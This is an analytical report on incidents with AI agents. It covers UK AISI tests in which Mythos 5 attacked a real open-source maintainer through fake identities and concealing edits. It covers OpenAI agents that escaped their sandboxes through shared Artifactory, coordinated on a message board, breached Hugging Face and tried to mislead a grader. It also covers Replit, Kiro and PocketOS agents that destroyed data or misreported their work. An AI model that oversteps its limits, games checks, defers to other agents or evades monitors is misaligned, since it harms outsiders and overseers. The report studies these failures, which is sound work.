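In the case described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. From July 25 to 28, it ran 122 attempts with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

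Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). This is better evidence of a difference between them than the three-way comparison in Anthropic's July report, because the two models attempted the same kind of challenge under the same conditions.

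The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. One early transgression could therefore make later ones easier, so counting each run separately overstates the evidence.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another person, suspecting the code was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only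 human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute named four contributing factors:

- The agents pursued their goal persistently and tried routes that nobody had intended.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible without going out of scope.
- Internet access was open, and no monitor had the job of watching for out-of-scope actions as they happened.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or not to deceive people.

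The faulty prompt differs from the connection, which was accidental in Irregular's tests and deliberate here. The prompt blocked the legitimate route, much as the missing target and broken abort command did in Anthropic's incidents. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had found that blocking the official procedure had the strongest influence on whether their agents took a forbidden shortcut. But the blocked route does not fully explain the institute's case, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

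The scope was also less clear than the institute had assumed. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as off-limits, but did not explain how agents were allowed to use the open internet. The institute said it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It also admitted that, as models became more capable, it had been too slow to reconsider whether the risk of open internet access was still acceptable.

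The researchers later returned to the worst run to see whether better information would have stopped the agent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the site that hosted the project, "is genuinely real". Yet the agent treated the developers as part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued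 in 3 of 25 replays.

The researchers also found that Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. All the clearly invalid arguments they found, from Mythos 5 and other models, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas random errors would have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion.

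Mythos 5 behaved worst, but six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they stated that doing so would harm real people when asked. Asking a model whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor test of whether it will take that action during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over better to answering direct questions than to difficult, multi-step work, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

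Researchers simulated all the responses from the outside world in these replays, so an agent that called its surroundings fake was right, which makes improvements in newer models hard to interpret. In Anthropic's own simulation of such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the agent had described some part of the situation as fake. A newer model might attack less because it cares more about possible victims, or because it suspects that someone is testing its behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the change comes from improved training and how much from awareness of being evaluated.

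### Operational failure or alignment failure

Anthropic's July report described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools. By this account, the main fault was in how people set up the tests rather than in what the models learned in training.

A good deal of evidence supports the claim. Anthropic had given the agents false information about their environment, told them to break into other systems, and set no limits on where they could look. The network was open when it should have been closed, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. The agents pursued only the flag, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done or to pursue goals of their own. OpenAI's models had made a similar error in one of the same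 tests.

However, the claim was hard to reconcile with other parts of the same report. Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising a real company, so a false belief that it was in a simulation could not excuse it. The report also criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package, whatever it believed about its environment. The agent had spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to register an account, and had even searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one, which should have been a strong hint that it was no longer solving an exercise.

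The institute's case weakens the claim further. Its agents had internet access by design, so Mythos 5 did not need a false briefing about the network to attack outsiders. The false briefing may still have made the package incident more likely, but it can't fully explain this model's conduct.

Anthropic changed its position within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. After further experiments, the September assessment called the agents' behaviour misaligned.

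It also traced part of the problem to Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of them on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where only accepting failure was rewarded. Anthropic suspected that this training was making the model lazy, and employees found the version without it much more usable, so the company released that one. The company now calls leaving out the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

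This makes "alignment failure" a poor defence for the developer, because Anthropic controlled the training as well as the prompt. The operational and alignment faults also reinforced each other. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads logs afterwards, was supposed to catch mistakes in the set-up. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the agent's biased reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

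The evidence best supports treating both the open network and the agents' readiness to continue as causes. In Porter and colleagues' terms, each was a necessary part of what produced the harm. Closing the network would have prevented the harm however the agents behaved. The replays with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggest that better judgement by the agents would often have prevented it even with the network open.

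Anthropic's new rules for evaluators address both. Partners must normally seal their environments, check the seal before every test, confirm that the task is solvable and watch the agent as it works. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the network is open, whereas a claim that turns out to be false leaves the agent to work out what else might be false.

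Much of this evidence comes from organisations investigating their own failures. Anthropic studied its models with its own tools, and Irregular had a commercial interest in how people understood the incidents. The companies published a good deal that reflects badly on them, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic has released a full log only for the package incident.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to independently investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement covers eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from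 August, so it does not replace an independent reading of the incident logs. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

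## Case report: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Agents in the tests run by Irregular and the UK institute could reach the internet from the start, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had to break out first. They escaped through shared software that OpenAI had given them for another purpose, and hundreds of them then worked together on the attack. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report that traces the events back to training runs in May, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

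### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from Artifactory, a third-party product that OpenAI hosted on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch that software, and many agents used the same credential to access Artifactory.

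On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it had no way to get. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. The attempt failed and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent could not download a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in a different sandbox might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use Artifactory as a message board. This required no hacking, because the shared credential already let agents leave files there.

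On May 13, another agent needed the same protein file. This one had approved internet access, but when ordinary searches failed, it guessed that the task came from Hugging Face and used a stranger's exposed access token to look there.

By May 26, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them use it to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited a different flaw and gained administrator control of Artifactory.

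### The warnings and the restart

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. They also recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

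The agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator powers. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

The repairs did not change the tasks or the models, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were getting out through Artifactory again. By that evening they had a new message board, which worked without the credential OpenAI had removed.

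OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, although responders had identified it on June 27. Under Porter and colleagues' conditions, a party is to blame only if it could have foreseen the harm. The company as a whole held most of the relevant information, but the people deciding whether to restart may not have had it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI comes much closer to admitting that it fell short of a reasonable standard.

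### The intrusion

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between July 10 and July 13, agents found Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet. They combined these with previously unknown flaws in the company's software to take over parts of its production systems, and copied some private data and code. They also used other outsiders' accounts and systems. The leaked credentials and the flaws were also necessary for the harm, but that does not make Hugging Face as responsible as OpenAI, whose agents exploited them.

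Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about a week passed before OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about activity on its infrastructure.

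OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on the main message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

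The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, and mainly wanted to learn how the test was graded. Their instructions were to use only the flaw that each task specified, and they expected a grader to check whether they had done so because they had read the published description of ExploitGym. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the grader, or information about it, as a reason. An AI model classified the agents' reasons, and the researchers did not check its labels closely. Some agents also tried to mislead the grader, including by altering parts of the record of their own actions.

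OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. The rule about method unintentionally gave agents that could not do their task as specified a reason to make their answers look legitimate, and their efforts to do so led to the attack.

### Impossible tasks as a cause

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks behind it gives

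(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If agents had discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, for instance, they would have discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the time agents spent searching may have mattered more than whether their tasks were impossible. Agents stopped once they solved their tasks, so those with hard tasks had more time to find the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part. The 93% figure describes which tasks agents discussed, not which agents attacked.

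An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, either. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be attacked through the flaw the task specifies. If the same share of tasks cannot be solved as specified, that is between 270 and 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that models had found correct answers to some of these by a route the task did not allow, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted those answers.

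A proper test would give identical agents solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task, with the same limits on time and reasoning. The blocked procedures in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment come closest to this, and the logs from July are consistent with its result. The agent that started the main message board posted its first request for help after concluding that its task was impossible as specified. Another agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

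Impossible tasks were probably a cause, but they were not enough on their own. If 20,000 agents had been spread evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, but only about 1,200 agents in total joined the main message board.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model partly by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a high score more common. After the incident, the company searched the records of that training and found that agents had sometimes earned high scores by acting outside their permitted limits.

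In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no option for setting it. The agent explored its surroundings, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. In another, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it exploited a weakness in the set-up to reach the original and copied it. Both agents received a reward.

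This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing along data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate exercises in which agents had an official tool for working together.

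Some of the training also took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Agents could succeed by leaving the sandbox, so training reinforced that behaviour and made the resulting model more likely to test the next sandbox for leaks. Rebuilding Artifactory in July could not undo this effect on the model.

The evidence for this last step is incomplete. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in the tests. A rise during one training run shows that the behaviour and the rewards were correlated, but many other things change as a model trains. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but that share does not show whether it was more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the total number of agents running on each model is unknown. Training a second copy without the faulty exercises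 would be a much better test.

If training did contribute, that does not excuse OpenAI, because it chose the exercises and the rewards, although it did not intend this result. OpenAI says occasional faults and misconfigurations are hard to avoid across so many training exercises. That is believable, but it is also a reason to expect models to learn from the faults.

### Agents that recognised the limit and joined anyway

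Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Agents often wrote that it was not. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers looked for such statements in samples of 10 to 30 records, so they could not say exactly how common the statements were. But of the four accounts of the clinics' lost records, the one in which the agent knew the limit and crossed it fits this case best.

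Doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. Agents had come to treat each other's messages as authority to act, although no person had given the senders any authority to pass on.

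Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take any part in the attack. It saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes other agents that refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." The agents in the attack ran on only two models, so the refusals suggest that neither the model nor the environment made joining inevitable. Nobody has established why some agents joined and others refused.

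One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited objections. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that objected was apparently the same one that had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the records found three to six agents that had considered it. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others could see no way to do it. A clear way to report a problem or give up might have helped, as it did in Anthropic's replays, but it might not work as well for agents already taking part in a group effort.

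### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

OpenAI's public products include instructions that encourage a model to stay within bounds and software that controls how it works. The company ran ExploitGym without either and, as is usual in such tests, without the filters that block hacking.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the production instructions and software reduced this tendency by a factor of more than 100. One passage of the technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up, and another attributes it to the set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

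This is good evidence that the set-up was a cause, and it agrees with the earlier experiments on stated limits. It is also awkward for OpenAI, which ran the test and already had something that might have prevented most of the harm.

It is weaker evidence about the model. The claim that the tendency "can drop" this far may describe the best result, not a typical one. A ratio also doesn't show how often the model still attacks. If the same factor had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Seven agents might never have built up a working message board. But a single agent's discovery had brought hundreds of others into the attack, so reducing the number of attackers a hundredfold would not necessarily reduce the damage as much.

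The experiment changed the instructions and the software together, so it does not show which of them made the difference. It also does not show that the tendency is gone. An operator can replace the instructions, and Anthropic's replays suggest that reminders become much less effective as an agent keeps working. This model appears much safer in one set-up than in another, so the choice of set-up matters, but the model's own dispositions could still lead to harm.

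OpenAI also did not monitor these tests, although it had systems that read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had no outside evaluator running its tests. It trained the models, configured the sandboxes, ran the tests and decided when to restart them. Preventing another incident depends a great deal on knowing whether the fault lay mostly in the models or in their surroundings, but in this case either answer shifts little responsibility to another organisation.

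### How rare the combination was

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals.

None of the three was unusual by July. OpenAI says it cannot easily guarantee that every training task is solvable, and it had trained the research model to persist. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. In the July runs, agents set up another message board about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had a general tendency to create such boards. Agents had already misused Hugging Face on May 26, when some used exposed tokens to create a repository there, although OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

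On July 19, agents running on an internal model other than the two in the attack found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of Artifactory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from sandboxes.

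OpenAI's description is better supported if it refers to the outcome. The attack depended on several previously unknown software flaws and on a few discoveries that spread quickly to other agents. With slightly different luck, the July tests might have produced only a message board, with no victim. But Perrow expected accidents in systems like this one, where tens of thousands of agents shared one poorly isolated service and acted faster than anyone was monitoring them.

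After the events of May and June, it was much easier to foresee that agents stuck on impossible tasks would try to get out again, though hardly anyone could have foreseen the exact route into Hugging Face. California, which sued OpenAI in November, calls the attack foreseeable.

### What outside investigators could see

Within days, OpenAI faced pressure to disclose more about the incident. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and for details that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

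OpenAI published a detailed timeline, but Forlini notes that it left out the prompt. This omission matters because one sentence in the prompt had made a large difference in *CheatBench*. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms.

Shortly before agreeing to investigate, METR described what a thorough inquiry into such an incident would need. The access it received at OpenAI was narrower than that.

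| What METR had proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | No access to the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 records, covering a bit over 90% of message board activity from July 7 to July 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
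| Retraining without parts of the data | None |

OpenAI chose the dates and could redact non-public information. It excluded from the investigation its own response to the incident and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators spent six days on its premises. Because there was so much material, they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

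Critics said an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent, because the company under investigation decided what the investigators could see and whether to invite them back. The investigators wrote that concern about discouraging companies from allowing such inquiries had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions and said the report flagged every important redaction. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

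OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they pointed out gaps. Their first collection of records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and the company invited them back twice to study more. With the fuller records, their account of what the agents did and wrote is fairly reliable, apart from details that only an AI model had checked. Their findings about why the agents did it are less certain, because the claim that training rewarded the behaviour rests on OpenAI's own analysis, which no outsider has been able to test by running or retraining the model.

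OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of its training. As of August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and in all tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, similar to training that Anthropic regretted leaving out of Mythos 5.

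The new monitoring helps only if agents cannot get around it. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several previously unknown weaknesses in the internal system OpenAI had used up to July 21. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

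## Incidents in live business systems, and what the infrastructure lacked

The agents in the security tests were told to break into computers. Agents in ordinary companies do routine work, such as repairing code or changing settings, but some have still destroyed systems that people depended on. Most of the evidence comes from statements by the companies involved, which had customers and reputations to protect. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product, so these statements are fairly good evidence of what an agent could reach and which safeguard was missing. It is harder to tell from them why the agent acted, because they quote only fragments of what it wrote.

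### Replit: one database for testing and live use

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application by describing what he wanted to an agent from the coding platform Replit. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the application's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), which reproduces many of the posts about the incident, reports that the agent admitted running the command "db:push" without asking. Commands with that name usually alter a database's structure to match a program's code, so the command that destroyed the data may not have looked like a deletion.

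The agent could reach live data because the application used a single database for development and for real users. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined this. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so the freeze existed only as text in the conversation. It also had no mode in which Lemkin could discuss plans with the agent without letting it change anything.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation, so it may have been uninformed rather than deceptive. However, LatestLY also reports that the agent had made up 4,000 users and misreported test results. The agent said it deleted the data because it "panicked" when database queries came back empty. That explanation should also be treated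 with caution, because a model explaining a command afterwards may have no reliable access to what produced it.

Masad accepted fault, calling the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised Lemkin a refund. SaaStr puts the shared database first among the causes and partly concedes that it should have checked. The Stack called the affair a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing what the agent said about the restore function. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a claim, but that the same things would still have happened. He is right, since the data was already gone when the agent made the claim, and believing it could only have prolonged the loss.

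### Kiro: a disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's commercial coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Reuters, the newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newsletter Last Week in AWS describes the action as a teardown and replacement using CloudFormation, Amazon's tool for building computer environments from templates. Rebuilding from a template is a routine way to get a clean environment when nobody is using the old one.

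Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. But in the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

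These accounts are largely compatible. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and anyone using that role could indeed have deleted the environment. But the permissions explain only why the deletion was possible. An engineer repairing a live service by hand with the same permissions would probably have tried something milder first. By Porter and colleagues' test, the agent's choice and the excessive role were both causes. Calling the outage an AI error makes little difference to which company was responsible, because Amazon employed the engineer, ran the service and built the agent. The label matters more to customers deciding whether to buy Kiro.

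The parties also disagree about a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said in a published statement that the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". In the Financial Times, however, the company said only that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which does not rule out an effect on a service that customers do not see.

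Amazon disputed another Financial Times report in March 2026, this one about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that the tools had not caused it. But Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

### PocketOS: a stray token and vanished backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, it lost its production database in much the same way the invented company lost the clinics' records. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account from the victim's side, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before he knew whether the data would be recovered.

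The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy used to test changes before they go live. When it found that two credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It looked for a way to do so and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the live volume, along with its backups, in nine seconds.

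The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data from its off-site disaster backups. Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, and Crane has confirmed the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* states that a three-month gap remained, but this probably describes the situation before the recovery.

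Crane blames Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for advertising guardrails that did not work, and blames Railway even more. He leaves the question of the model's responsibility for a later article. Anysphere is hard to place in the table of parties because it builds software around a model that another company trained and that Anysphere's customers deploy. The Deep Dive reports that neither Anysphere nor Anthropic had made a public statement.

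Railway gave differing accounts of the deletion. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, first told Crane that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he later blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, assigns Railway more of the responsibility. Deletions made from Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but those sent through its API took effect immediately. He also writes that Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but that the process for creating a token did not make clear which kind to choose.

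Crane says Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all, but the disagreement is partly about what "narrow" means. Railway could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, while Crane wanted to limit what the token could do there. A token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

PocketOS was also careless in leaving a working token where the agent could read it and in keeping no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which is a reasonable defence if the token page gave no warning. He has less of an excuse for the backups, because by his own account Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

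When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but it is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's explanation. The main rule it quoted was about destructive commands in version-control software and did not mention storage volumes. If the reply is accurate, the agent was wrong about which environment the deletion would affect, and it also overstepped, since nobody had asked it to delete anything even in staging.

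### What the infrastructure assumed about its users

Railway designed its programming interface for engineers and their scripts. The interface ran any command sent with a valid token. This worked as long as the people using the tokens had certain habits, which nobody had needed to write into the software.

One assumption behind the infrastructure was that users work slowly. A person repairing a staging environment might spend an hour looking for a token, and could mention the problem to a colleague in the meantime. Abdelwahab observes that agents move faster and take more steps. At PocketOS, nobody had a chance to intervene between the search for a token and the deletion. Speed mattered less in the Replit case, where a slower deletion would have done just as much damage.

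The infrastructure also relied on the assumption that users would recognise a live system. Abdelwahab writes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them identically, but an agent may be wrong about which is which. The assumption failed at PocketOS, if the agent's explanation is true. At Replit, it failed for the customer as well, because Lemkin did not know that the development and live databases were the same. Public accounts of the Kiro outage do not establish whether the agent recognised that customers were using the environment.

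The third assumption, that people hesitate before destroying things, failed in all three cases. Someone who has just received eleven warnings in capital letters will normally ask before running a command on a database, and a person who finds a stranger's key will normally wonder whether they may use it. Because most people behave this way, companies could leave destructive commands lightly protected.

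Finally, companies expected to be able to identify users afterwards. The three cases challenge this assumption less clearly, since each victim knew whose agent had caused the harm. But the infrastructure's records did not reliably distinguish an agent from a person. Kiro had an engineer's permissions, and Railway's interface treated the PocketOS request like any other with a valid token. The problem is much more serious when the victim has no connection to the agent's operator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's credentials, and OpenAI took days to learn that the agents were its own.

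### Knight Capital: an older loss with a full investigation

Automated systems were breaking such assumptions long before language models. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and its investigation is far more complete than anything available on the three recent cases. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

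Knight's router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held code called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting.

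A technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened, the reused setting activated the new code on seven servers and the old code on the eighth. Without its counter, the old code kept sending orders long after the customers' requests had been filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those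 servers too.

The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation, and that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. The Kiro outage at Amazon similarly involved a missing second approval, and the company afterward made peer review mandatory for production access.

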